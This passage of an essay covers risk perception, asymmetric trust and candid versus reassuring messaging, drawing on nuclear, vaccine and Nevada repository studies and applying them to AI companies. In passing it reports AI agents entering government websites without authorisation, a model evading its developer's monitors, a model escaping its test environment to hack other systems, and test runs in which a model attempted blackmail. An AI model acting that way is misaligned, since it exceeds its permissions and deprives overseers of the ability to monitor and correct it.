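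The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time, and experts expected few if any later cancers. But it led to stricter regulation, higher construction costs and less use of reactors around the world. Some of that reaction may have been reasonable. If an accident is much more likely when operators do not understand their plant, it is strong evidence that they do not, however few people it hurts. But an event can also seem revealing merely because it is frightening and easy to remember.

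In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn and colleagues tried to explain how such a reaction spreads. News of an accident passes through scientists, agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends, who each drop some details and emphasise others. People then interpret what reaches them according to their values, their social circle and what the event seems to warn of. They may protest, stop buying or demand new rules, and those responses have further effects. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tonnes of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French cheesemakers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25% for every producer.

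The same process can make people too calm. Kasperson and colleagues give the examples of indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt, all of which kill people without causing much alarm. Allowing for both more fear and less is also a weakness of the framework, because it can then describe nearly any outcome afterwards. Kasperson and colleagues accepted that its power to predict still needed testing. They also rejected any distinction between a "true" risk and a socially distorted one, which goes too far. Public reaction can change how many people a hazard harms, but people can still be wrong about that number.

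OpenAI's disclosure in September 2026 that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation looks like a high-signal event. Whether agents will exceed their instructions elsewhere matters more than the damage to those websites.

### How much do the two factors explain?

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg has long argued that the psychometric paradigm explains less than it appears to. In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), he estimated that the standard qualities explain only about 20% of the variation in perceived risk. The much higher figures come from averaging many people's ratings, which removes most of the differences between individuals. A factor can therefore explain why the average person fears reactors more than bicycles without explaining why one person fears reactors more than a neighbour does.

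The paradigm's founders had found much the same in their own data. Across the averages for 30 hazards, dread correlated with perceived risk at 0.68, which accounts for 46% of the variation. When Slovic and colleagues compared the 95 laypeople with one another on one hazard at a time, the correlation fell to 0.19 on average, or about 4% of the variation. For nuclear power it was 0.24. Careless answers and different ways of using a seven-point scale lower such correlations, and if everybody dreads a hazard equally, dread cannot explain who fears it most. Slovic and colleagues called the result modest support for applying their theory to individuals, but that seems to overstate the support for dread itself.

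If dread explains why people fear AI more than they fear home appliances, a company that reduces dread might lower the average level of fear. But it could not assume that dread troubles any particular customer, who may instead be worried about a job, a child's homework or a stolen novel.

### How people rate AI

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024, revised August 2025) compared the views of 1,110 members of the public with those of 119 academic AI experts. The survey described 71 things AI might do or cause, such as creating many jobs, deciding legal cases or regarding humans as a threat. Participants judged how likely, risky and beneficial each was, and how good or bad it was overall.

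The experts thought the scenarios more likely than the public did, but saw less risk and more benefit in them. They also gave risk less weight, relative to benefit, in their overall judgment of a scenario. The two groups' views were close on AI that diagnoses illness and on criminal uses, and further apart on AI that decides court cases or makes political decisions. This may be because people object to AI holding power over them even when they accept its technical skill, but a survey of this kind cannot show their reasons.

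Each participant rated only 15 of the 71 scenarios, so each scenario received about 234 ratings from the public but only 25 from experts. The overall gap is therefore more reliable than the gap on any one scenario. Brauner and colleagues asked about risk and benefit rather than dread, novelty or control, so their results cannot be used to place AI on Slovic's map.

*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* introduces the Basel Risk Norms, a data set that matches the original design more closely. It contains ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including artificial intelligence, nuclear energy and vaccination, on nine psychometric qualities. This allows a direct comparison, but "artificial intelligence" is awkward to rate because it could mean a spam filter or an autonomous weapon. Slovic and colleagues raised the same problem about railways decades ago, since a derailment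 and a fire in a tunnel are very different accidents. The researchers did not know whether the two factors would reappear within a single technology.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. According to DIZH, a Zurich digitalisation initiative, participants worried more about immediate harms such as job loss and discrimination than about AI threatening humanity. Their concern about present harms stayed high even after they had read dramatic warnings. Judging by dread, one would expect human extinction to be the greatest fear, because nothing is more catastrophic or more fatal. People may discount extinction because they find it unlikely or remote, and the nine original scales do not measure either judgment.

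Unknown risk seems to matter too. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* reports that Americans' strongest concern about AI science was that it would have unintended consequences. Opinions did not improve between 2024 and 2025, even though more people were using AI. This fits poorly with *AGI imagined*, which predicts that people will see less risk in AI as it becomes familiar and useful, provided that no serious harm occurs. The prediction could still come true, since a year is a short time and AI incidents were in the news throughout it.

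In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the public thought a deadly or very costly AI disaster less likely than the experts did, so the public is not simply more frightened than the experts. Brauner's academics and the institute's panel were different people who answered different questions. A person can also find AI in courtrooms alarming and still think a major accident unlikely.

Experts also do not always worry about risks in proportion to their severity. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to pick the three AI risks that concerned them most over the next five years. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, chosen by 26.8% of them, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5%. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth for concern but twentieth for severity. One explanation Saeri and colleagues offer is that some dangers outside an expert's own field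 are more salient, a kind of effect psychologists have usually found in laypeople.

### Is dread a mistake?

People who treat dread as a bias can cite cases where it led to deaths. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006), the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared fatal crashes over the following year with those of earlier years. He estimated that about 1,500 people died on the roads because they had avoided planes, around six times the number of passengers and crew on the four hijacked flights. Some of them may have driven to avoid long security queues, so fear may not account for every death.

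Fear can also cause deaths by influencing policy. Japan shut down its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011 and replaced them with fossil fuels, which raised the price of electricity. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that people then used less energy and that more of them died in very cold weather. It estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population, and concluded that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident. The estimate leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution and any accident that the shutdown prevented. Governments could have kept the reactors closed and helped people pay for heating.

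Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power* describes a study in which people supported nuclear power more when they saw only its calculated risks and did not know which technology they were judging. This would be clear evidence of bias if the numbers included everything that mattered.

Slovic and colleagues argue that death counts leave out whether people agreed to a risk, whether those who bear it also get the benefits, and whether it could destroy a whole community at once. *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment* adds that people may reasonably judge a hazard by the kind of event it is as well as by its probability. On this view, someone can reasonably accept the danger of mountain climbing but reject a smaller danger from a nearby chemical plant.

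Fischhoff and two colleagues turned this into a formula for comparing energy technologies. It multiplies each component of a risk by its importance and adds up the results.

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x measures one component, such as deaths among the public, deaths among workers, illness, dread or unknown risk, and each w is the weight someone has chosen for it. Suppose one technology kills ten workers a year who chose the job, and another kills five bystanders who had no choice. With equal weights, the first is worse, by 10 to 5. If a bystander's death counts three times as much, the second is worse, by 15 to 10. People can therefore agree on the number of deaths and still disagree about which technology is worse, because they weight the deaths differently. Slovic and colleagues argue that scientists have no special insight into what the weights should be.

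Much of the dispute comes from using "dread" for both a forecast and a value judgement. Respondents who expected 100,000 deaths from a reactor accident were making a factual claim that could be wrong, and so is a traveller who thinks driving is safer than flying. Even somebody with good reasons to hate involuntary risks would want to know that driving is more likely to kill them. But accurate death rates don't answer the complaint that a company never asked people's permission to expose them to the risk. AI also has no long accident record, so a company cannot call the public's dread of it excessive in the way Gigerenzer could for flying.

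### What each calming message changes

A mascot such as Jolly or a Dot can make an agent feel familiar without changing its access to people's email. There is some reason to expect this familiarity to lower perceived risk. When Fox-Glassman and Weber used all nine qualities together to predict perceived risk, each point towards "new" on the seven-point scale was associated with about 14 more points of risk. These estimates are unstable because they come from only 30 hazards and nine closely related qualities. They also compare different technologies rather than the same one before and after an advertising campaign.

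A commercial that shows AI being helpful may also make it seem less risky. Brauner and colleagues describe a common pattern in which people see useful technologies as safer, though a technology can be both useful and dangerous. The pattern isn't universal, since Fox-Glassman and Weber found almost no relation between average ratings of risk and benefit.

Published test results and incident reports address unknown risk, so they can correct people's beliefs without necessarily calming anyone. In the 2013 data, hazards that participants thought the public understood well got higher risk scores than poorly understood ones, once the other qualities were taken into account. Nuclear power fell from being an outlier on unknown risk in 1978 to tenth of 30 hazards in 2013, but people still dreaded it.

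Something similar happened with AI at the Harvard event on existential risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 35 of the 89 attendees changed their estimate, 29 of them upwards. The average rise was 6 percentage points, and 12 among people who had known only a little about the subject. The speakers may have been persuasive. But a company that publishes data only to reassure people may find that the data doesn't reassure them, and may then be tempted to publish less.

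Comparing risks can also backfire. Kasperson and colleagues imagine regulators who announce that a contaminant in the water supply poses a very low risk compared with others. Residents may conclude that the regulators do not care about the people who will be harmed. The comparison may be accurate, but it addresses probability when people are asking about consent and responsibility. An AI company would make the same mistake if it told writers that its product is statistically safer than driving.

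Compensation addresses fairness. OpenAI's proposed wealth fund would change the distribution of gains and losses if a government created it, but proposing the fund in a policy paper does not yet change that distribution.

Control is different because it can change the hazard itself. If patients can refuse an AI diagnosis and see a doctor instead, those who refuse no longer face the system's errors, and those who accept have chosen to. If an agent must ask before it sends money, and cannot bypass that rule, its user can stop some mistakes before they happen. This reduces both dread and danger, but only if the control works. Drivers tend to feel that they control the risks of the road, which is one reason many used not to wear seat belts. A permission button that an agent can bypass would give its users the same false comfort. A right to refuse also doesn't protect people from the effects of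 other people's use of AI. Someone who never uses a chatbot can still lose a job to one, or receive a fraudulent call from a criminal who uses one.

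## Why trust is lost faster than it is gained

Most people cannot test for themselves whether an AI agent respects its permission button. They have to rely on the company that built it, so how dangerous the agent seems to them depends partly on how much they trust the company. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), Slovic argued that bad news about the people who manage a hazard lowers trust in them more than comparable good news raises it, which he called the asymmetry principle. He was writing soon after a nuclear industry advertising campaign in Nevada had failed to win residents' support for a planned waste repository.

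Slovic gave four reasons for the asymmetry. Bad events are easier to notice, because an accident or a lie happens on a particular day, while nobody reports a normal day at a power plant. When people notice both good and bad events, they give the bad ones more weight. They also find sources of bad news more believable than sources of good news. Finally, distrust tends to last, because people who distrust a company avoid dealing with it and interpret whatever they hear about it with suspicion.

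### Forty-five news stories about a nuclear plant

Slovic and his colleagues gave 103 students 45 invented news events about a nuclear power plant. The students decided whether each event would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers, and rated the size of the effect from 1 to 7. Many of the events came in opposite pairs. Half of the students gave a 6 or 7 to the news that people living near the plant were less healthy than average, while only 18.3% did so for the news that they were healthier than average.

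The good news that raised trust in the plant's managers the most was that a board of local citizens had the legal power to overrule them and shut the plant down. On the rating scale, 38.4% of respondents rated its effect 6 or 7.

These percentages count only the most extreme answers. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, reanalyzed the full set of ratings and found that bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points on average, while good news raised it by 3.07. Of the events they ranked, falsified records did the most damage, and donations to local charities were the good news that helped least. This suggests that AI companies may struggle to earn trust through fellowships and training schemes, although a job is worth more to the person who gets it than a donation to someone else.

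The students were predicting their reactions to imaginary news, and such predictions can be wrong. Real news arrives over months, mixed with other news, and people forget much of it. The study can't show how long a loss of trust lasts or whether it changes what people do. The students may also have been more hostile to nuclear power than most people, since students in Slovic's earlier rankings were much more worried about it than the business club members were.

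### One accident against seven quiet years

Some of the asymmetry is rational. Suppose a badly run plant has a serious accident on one day in 1,000 and a well-run plant on one day in 10,000, and a resident thinks there is a 10% chance that the local plant is badly run. By the likelihood test, an accident multiplies the odds that the plant is badly run by ten, which raises the chance to 53%. A day without one multiplies the odds by 0.999 ÷ 0.9999, which lowers the chance from 10% to 9.99%. It would take about 2,560 such days, or seven years, to cancel the effect of one accident.

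The same reasoning explains much of the gap between the two health stories. A leaking plant could make its neighbours ill, but even a perfectly run one would not make them healthier than average, so bad health is much better evidence about the managers than good health. Good and poor record-keeping are closer to opposites, but anyone who already assumed that a nuclear plant keeps proper records learns little from hearing that it does.

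A day without a reported accident is even weaker evidence of safety if accidents can go unnoticed. GPT-6 Astra can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors, so a month without a reported incident could mean that nothing went wrong or that something did and nobody noticed.

### People who already trust, and people who don't

Later studies suggest that people's existing beliefs affect their trust at least as much as whether the news is good or bad. If bad news always affected trust more than good news, trust in every industry would eventually collapse.

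*New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) reports two surveys, one about the nuclear industry and one about the food supply. People who already distrusted an industry trusted it less than others did after both good and bad news about it. In the nuclear survey, these people also considered bad news more informative than good news, which would help sustain their distrust.

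Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and again found that bad news had more effect than good news. This might have been because most of the British public opposed such food and people accepted news that suited their views. Comparing respondents by their views mostly supported this explanation, since firm supporters and firm opponents both interpreted events to fit their position. But bad news still had more effect among people in the middle.

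Eiser and White describe an experiment in which participants read about the same six good and six bad events, set in either the nuclear power or the pharmaceutical industry. Participants viewed the pharmaceutical industry less negatively. Bad news had more effect for nuclear power, but good news had more effect for pharmaceuticals.

A real accident can also change opinions less than one might expect. Eiser had surveyed people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and he and his colleagues questioned them again afterwards. Opposition had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well.

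Lost trust can sometimes return quickly. James and Marks (2006), in *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers*, used European Commission surveys to track British confidence in the companies, universities and governments that develop and control biotechnology. That confidence fell from 40% in 1996 to 34% in 1999, during a run of alarming stories about modified crops, and then rose to 50% by 2002. It rose even though news broke in 2000 that British farmers had unknowingly planted unapproved modified seed on up to 600 farms. Press coverage became scarcer and friendlier after 1999, which probably helped. The figures do not show that good news affects trust as much as bad news does.

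### Policies, false alarms and cover-ups

Eiser and White also sorted Slovic's 45 items into single events, such as an accident, and general policies, such as careful selection and training of staff. They then summarised a second study designed to compare the two. The table shows how much, on average, trust in nuclear managers rose with good news and fell with bad news.

| Study | Good event | Good policy | Bad event | Bad policy |
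|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovic's data (maximum 7) | 2.50 | 3.64 | 5.10 | 4.35 |
| Second study (maximum 3) | 0.83 | 1.69 | 1.55 | 1.68 |

In the second study, a good policy raised trust about as much as a bad policy lowered it. A policy covers many occasions, so it is better evidence of how a plant is run than one good deed. But the study presented these policies as facts. When an AI company announces a careful testing policy, the public may not believe that the company follows it.

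A further experiment was about mistakes. Someone who watches for danger can correctly raise the alarm or correctly give the all-clear, but they can also miss a real danger or raise a false alarm. Participants read about all four outcomes at a nuclear plant, once with managers who told the public and once with managers who kept quiet.

Trust rose when managers shut the plant and warned residents, even though the cause turned out to be a faulty warning system. It rose more after this false alarm than after managers openly reported a real danger. Trust fell most by far when managers missed a danger and concealed it. It fell much less when they admitted the miss, although in that story they had ignored a corroding tank that later leaked poison into the environment. Eiser and White call these findings preliminary and point out that they tested only single incidents. People may be less forgiving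 of repeated false alarms.

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra resembles an openly announced alarm in the nuclear experiment. The public cannot tell whether the model would have caused serious harm, but in the experiment such alarms raised trust whether or not the danger was real. The company's admission that its agents had entered government websites is more like an admitted miss, which should reduce trust somewhat, but much less than if a journalist had uncovered it first. The comparison is limited because the participants were judging reactor managers and did not have to wonder what else the managers were hiding.

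A mistake can also reduce trust in people who had no part in it. In another of Eiser and White's experiments, participants lost trust in a doctor who wrongly judged a situation safe and, to a smaller degree, in doctors in general. If the same is true of AI developers, a company that falsely reassures the public damages its competitors' credibility as well as its own, so it has less reason to be careful than if it bore all the damage itself.

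### Candid and reassuring messages compared

During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments had to recommend new vaccines before they knew everything about them, which gave researchers a good opportunity to test candour. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, who read either openly stated drawbacks of a vaccine, openly stated advantages, or vague reassurance. Openness about drawbacks made people less willing to accept the vaccine but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to accept it, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

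Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, tested what happens when a confident statement turns out to be wrong. In November 2020, 328 British adults imagined hearing a government representative announce a vaccine. In one group's version, the representative confirmed that the vaccine was 60% effective and would significantly reduce infections. In the other's, the representative said it was between 50% and 70% effective, explained that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and said it would "hopefully" reduce infections. Both groups then read that the most reliable research had found it was closer to 40% effective.

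Before the bad news, the two groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated. Trust then fell in both groups, but it fell further among people who had heard the confident announcement. The gap was 0.34 standard deviations, so the typical person in the candid group ended up more trusting than about 63% of the confident group. The candid representative was wrong too, since 40% lies outside the range of 50% to 70%, but the candid announcement still helped. The two announcements differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot show whether the range, the explanation or the more modest promises made the difference.

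In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns tested the effect of a margin of uncertainty alone. They gave 2,165 British adults the same estimate of a vaccine's safety or effectiveness, with or without the margin. Adding it did not significantly reduce belief in the figures or willingness to take the vaccine. When later data were worse than the estimate but still within the margin, people who had seen the margin kept more confidence in the vaccine than those who had not. The study did not measure trust in the source, so it supports only part of what Batteux and colleagues found.

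Reassurance can still win more support than candour. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) gave 1,034 British adults one of two texts about building a nuclear power station. One was a persuasive text that drew on the government's case for the project, and the other was a balanced text that set out risks, benefits and uncertainties. Readers trusted the balanced text slightly more (4.92 out of 7, compared with 4.70), but those who read the persuasive text were more likely to support the power station. Support was not measured beforehand, so it is unclear whether the persuasive text increased it or the balanced text reduced it. In a similar test with vaccines, the two texts produced equal trust and willingness to be vaccinated on average. In both tests, people who were sceptical of the technology trusted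 the balanced text more.

Candour also has to match the evidence. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its public information on vaccines and autism, which had reflected the scientific consensus, to stress uncertainty. The University of Copenhagen (2026) describes an online experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans read different versions of the CDC's text. According to LISAvienna, a Viennese life-science organisation, the researchers concluded that messages stressing uncertainty in this way create unwarranted doubt and undermine trust in health authorities. Exaggerating uncertainty misleads people just as hiding it does, including when a company or campaigner presents a well-understood AI risk as a complete mystery.

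### What happens when AI companies own up

Much of the recent research on disclosure and AI concerns a different admission, that somebody used AI. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organisations that disclosed using AI lost trust because their work seemed less legitimate. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, 2026), 40 participants read news articles, and a detailed note about the use of AI lowered their trust while a single line did not. Both kinds of note made readers more likely to check the sources. If the articles deserved checking, the readers who trusted them less may have judged them more accurately. These results show that honesty does not always raise trust, but a journalist who used a chatbot is in a different position from a developer whose model misbehaved.

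Openness is also only one reason to trust someone. Eiser and White's review of the research lists knowledge and concern for the public as others. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) includes separate questions on whether AI developers put safety over profits and whether they can control the systems they make. A company that admits losing control of a model may look more honest but less competent.

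Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how people reacted to an actual AI incident. In a dial test, focus group members turn a dial to register their reactions as they listen. In July, Engagious cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to try to persuade people that AI could be catastrophic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its closed test environment and hacked others, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

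Engagious also tested an optimistic script, and participants did not believe its promises about health, food and the economy. All this fits Slovic's view that specific bad events carry more weight than general good news. But the groups were small, the firm did not assign people to scripts at random, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds. It was also looking for arguments in favour of regulation, so its script may not have made the strongest case for optimism. Amodei expresses similar doubts about optimistic messages in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), where he says that most people find talk of AI curing cancer deceptive and that actually curing it would restore trust.

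### Calm now or belief later

A company that has to choose between a confident message and a candid one can compare what it gains today with what it might lose later. The confident message is worth sending only if

calm gained now > chance of being contradicted × extra trust lost if contradicted

Suppose that a confident message calms people by 0.1 standard deviations more than a candid one, and that a contradiction lowers trust by an extra 0.34 standard deviations, as in the vaccine experiment. If the company values calm and trust equally, the confident message is the better choice only when the chance of a contradiction is below 29%. AI developers release new models several times a year and often learn about the models' faults after release, so the chance that a broad promise of safety will be contradicted could easily be higher than that.

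The experiments suggest that how much a company gains by sounding confident depends on what it would otherwise admit. Studies by Batteux and colleagues and by Stedtnitz and colleagues found that admitting uncertainty did almost no immediate harm, so a company loses little by publishing a range instead of a single figure. But Petersen and colleagues found that admitting a known drawback put people off the vaccine, so a company that says its agent sometimes acts without permission should expect to lose some customers.

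Candour may also put a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals stay quiet. After Anthropic disclosed alarming test results for its model Claude Opus 4, including attempts at blackmail, Fortune (2025) suggested that the attention might lead other developers to share less about their own models. People who read only the headlines could conclude that the most open company has the most dangerous product. Executives may also give too little weight to a later loss of trust, because reassurance brings sales this quarter and may not be contradicted until after they have left.

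But a company also needs people to believe its bad news. If OpenAI found a fault in Dots and told users to disconnect their email accounts immediately, the more cynical users might ignore the warning.

### Is there any trust left to lose?

An executive might reply that the public already distrusts AI companies so much that another reassuring advertisement can't do any harm. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), which presents polling by Morning Consult, offers some support for this. AI was the tenth most distrusted of 198 brand categories. In May 2026, only 13% of Americans agreed that AI companies are upfront about the limitations and risks of their products, and 36% did not trust AI at all.

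But the same polling shows that trust can still fall. The share who did not trust AI at all had been 27% the previous August. Net trust in a brand is the share of people who trust it minus the share who distrust it. The average for ten leading AI brands doubled from about 6 points in January 2025 to 12 in October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Over the year to April, xAI lost 5.5 points while Google's Gemini gained 6. Laughlin notes that the decline began during a wave of stories about layoffs, deepfakes and chatbots' effects on mental health, but the poll cannot show that those stories caused it.

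Many people have not decided whether to trust AI companies. In the spring of 2026, 44% of Americans had no opinion on whether to trust OpenAI, 73% had none on Anthropic and 80% had none on xAI. When Verasight asked people whether they would rather trust the government or Anthropic to determine whether a model is safe, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to say (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*). If Poortinga and Pidgeon's findings carry over to AI, these undecided people are the ones whom bad news affects more than good news, so the companies have a lot of potential trust to lose.

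The executive has a better case with people who firmly distrust the industry. Cvetkovich and colleagues' surveys suggest that these people will remain suspicious whatever they hear, so a soothing advertisement may do the company little harm with them, but it is also unlikely to win them over. Kerr and colleagues found that sceptics were the readers who trusted a balanced text more than a persuasive one, although the average gain in trust in the nuclear experiment was only about a fifth of a standard deviation.

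## Earlier industries that tried to calm the public

Most experiments on reassurance test one message on one day, but a real campaign runs for months, while opponents answer it and accidents happen. Several industries have run such campaigns, and we know from polls, lawsuits and leaked plans what some of them were trying to do and how people reacted. The fullest record comes from Nevada, where the nuclear industry's advertising failed shortly before Slovic wrote about trust.

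### The Nevada Initiative

Nuclear power plants produce spent fuel that stays dangerous for many thousands of years. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain, about 100 miles from Las Vegas, as the only site that the US Department of Energy would study for a permanent underground repository. Sites in Texas and Washington state had also been candidates. The Council of State Governments' *Public Involvement in Radioactive Waste Management Decisions* notes that the Speaker and the majority leader of the House of Representatives came from those two states, while three of Nevada's four members of Congress were in their first term. Many Nevadans concluded that Congress had chosen the site for political rather than geological reasons.

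The nuclear industry needed a nuclear waste repository in Nevada, and in January 1991 a trade group, the American Nuclear Energy Council, began to fund a three-year, $8.7 million campaign called the Nevada Initiative. Stauber and Rampton (1995), in *Nevada Bets Against Nuclear Waste*, report that local political insiders, including an adviser to Governor Bob Miller, designed the campaign. Television advertisements began that autumn, narrated by Ron Vitto, a popular former sportscaster. In one, a train rammed a truck carrying a waste cask to show that the cask would survive. In others, government scientists explained that nuclear waste would not explode, or said that living near a nuclear plant would not cause cancer.

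About three weeks into the advertising, a poll found that 72.4% of Nevadans had seen it. Of those, fewer than 15% said it had made them more supportive of the repository, while 32% said it had made them less supportive. Almost half said they did not believe the advertisements. If Nevadans had been able to vote on the repository, 73.8% would have opposed it.

Stauber and Rampton attribute this poll to pollsters working for the industry, but it appears to have come from opponents of the repository. According to the Reno Gazette-Journal's *Friends, foes claiming support in polls on Yucca Mountain project* (1991), they announced the results after Decision Research questioned more than 500 Nevadans between 25 October and 7 November. The firm had already polled for the state government, which was fighting the project. Slovic and his co-authors on the main scholarly account of the campaign also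 worked there, though none of these ties makes the figures wrong.

Ed Davis, the trade group's vice-president, had testified that the advertisements were meant strictly "to inform and educate the public." Then a utility executive passed the confidential plan to an anti-nuclear group, and Rachel's Hazardous Waste News' *Nuclear Industry Discovers Solution to Waste Problem* (1991) printed parts of it. The planners wrote that advertising would move hostile Nevadans "into the undecided camp" and give "air cover" to politicians who wanted to negotiate benefits for the state. They had trained a "truth squad" of scientists to answer critics and intended to hire local reporters to put the industry's case to other journalists. In a covering letter, the president of Florida Power asked other utilities to help pay and reminded them how sensitive the document would be if it became public.

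State officials attacked the campaign for weeks. Two Las Vegas disc jockeys parodied each new advertisement with a character called "Ron Ditto", who had given up his audience's respect in exchange for money. A restaurant put a tomato through the same tests as the waste casks and advertised it as a high-quality tomato. The trade group eventually gave up the campaign.

*Institutional Trust, Information, and Risk Perceptions* (Mushkatel and Pijawka, 1992) reports a survey of 701 people in the Las Vegas area at the end of June 1992. About 65% had seen or heard the advertisements, and of those who rated them, 35% had no confidence at all that they were truthful. Only 3.3% said the advertisements had raised their trust in the government's ability to build a repository, while almost 41% said their trust had fallen. The paper also reports that 60% did not change their minds, but these three figures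 add up to 104%, so at least one is wrong. Even if the error is entirely in the 41%, those who lost trust outnumbered those who gained it by more than ten to one.

A magnitude 5.6 earthquake struck about 12 miles from Yucca Mountain during the survey, after 273 interviews, and made people more worried about the repository. Mushkatel and Pijawka report comparisons of answers from before and after the earthquake where they found significant differences, but give none for the questions about advertising.

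### Did the advertisements backfire?

Polls on the repository itself don't support the idea that the industry's multimillion-dollar advertising turned Nevadans against it. *The 1991 Nevada State Telephone Survey* (Flynn, Mertz and Slovic, 1991) gives figures from before the advertising, and the WISE News Communique (1994), an anti-nuclear newsletter, reports a later poll for the state.

| Date of poll | Area | Opposed to the repository |
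|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Nevada | 69.4% |
| 1990 | Nevada | 77.0% |
| March–April 1991 | Nevada | 80.2% |
| October–November 1991, during the advertising | Nevada | 73.8% |
| June–July 1992 | Las Vegas area | 74% |
| Reported in 1994 | Nevada | 69% |

Opposition was about six points lower during the advertising than it had been that spring, slightly more than chance would usually produce with samples of about 500. But the advertising may not have caused the drop. The 1990 and 1992 polls used different questions, and opposition had already risen by more than ten points between 1989 and 1991 without any such campaign. In the Las Vegas area, opposition barely changed, from 76.5% before the advertising to 74% afterwards.

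A third of viewers said they had become less supportive, yet opposition did not grow, probably because most of them were already against the repository. People who dislike an advertisement often tell pollsters that it put them off, but existing opponents who say this don't add to the number of people opposed. The campaign clearly failed to win Nevadans over and probably lost the repository programme some trust, but there is little evidence that it created new opponents.

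The campaign may also have achieved part of its less public aim, which was to give cover to politicians who were willing to negotiate. In February 1993, a poll for the trade group found that 82% of 750 people thought the state legislature should begin discussing benefits. Some legislators were interested, although the Council of State Governments reports that people attributed this to the loss of jobs at the Nevada Test Site, where the government had tested nuclear weapons. The state's own later poll asked a different question and also produced the result its sponsor wanted, with 64% saying Nevada should turn down any deal.

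### Why agreeing with the experts was not enough

The industry's message was close to what many specialists believed. *The Nevada initiative* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1993) states that most scientists considered the repository's risks acceptably small, and *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Nuclear Waste* (Slovic, Layman and Flynn) describes a prevailing view among technical experts that deep burial could be safe. The leaked plan contains no sign that the planners privately thought otherwise. They misled people about the campaign's purpose, but there is much less reason to think they lied about the hazard.

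But an expert who supports deep burial can still doubt that a particular site is suitable. Nevada's officials argued in *Yucca Mountain* that the site was exceptionally bad. The Energy Secretary formally found it suitable in 2002, but the Obama administration abandoned it in 2010, citing science. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The "scientization" of Yucca Mountain* notes that most press coverage focused instead on Obama's ties to Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader from Nevada. Because the repository never opened, nobody has been able to test the industry's prediction in practice.

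*The Nevada initiative* gives three reasons for the campaign's failure. The managers misunderstood what the dispute was about, attempted a covert manipulation that came to light, and lacked the public trust they needed to talk credibly about risk.

The surveys support the first reason. In the spring of 1991, 90% of Nevadans agreed that residents should have the final say on the repository, and 62% thought that it could harm tourism. Whether a cask can survive a train crash is irrelevant to both concerns. The cask advertisement also does not seem to have calmed people about transport. In 1992, 69% of those surveyed in Las Vegas rated the risk of transporting the waste at 8 or more out of 10, while 54% rated the risk of the repository itself that high.

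If the leak came a few weeks after the first poll, as Stauber and Rampton report, it cannot explain the poor reception in that poll. It may well have contributed to the loss of trust that Mushkatel and Pijawka found the following summer.

Distrust of the Department of Energy was older than the campaign. In the spring of 1991, 64% of Nevadans did not believe that the department would promptly disclose serious problems at Yucca Mountain. They had some grounds for doubt. In 1973, a tank at the government's Hanford site in Washington state leaked 115,000 gallons of highly radioactive liquid over 51 days, while the readings that would have revealed the leak sat unread on someone's desk. A task force that the Energy Secretary set up in 1991 concluded that distrust of the department was "not irrational." Someone could accept everything the experts said about Yucca Mountain's geology and still doubt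 that the department would run the site properly.

The source of a message also seems to have mattered. In the 1992 survey, 46% said they would be likely to change their view if a neutral source told them the risks were lower than they thought, compared with 33% if the Department of Energy told them. Respondents were predicting their own reactions, so the true effect of a neutral messenger could be smaller. They trusted university scientists most, rating them 6.4 out of 10, and gave utility industry scientists 4.7.

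### The tobacco companies' Frank Statement

In December 1953, American researchers reported that cigarette tar painted on the skin of mice caused tumours. Studies of patients had already linked smoking to lung cancer. The heads of the largest tobacco companies met in New York, hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, and published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* in more than 400 newspapers on 4 January 1954.

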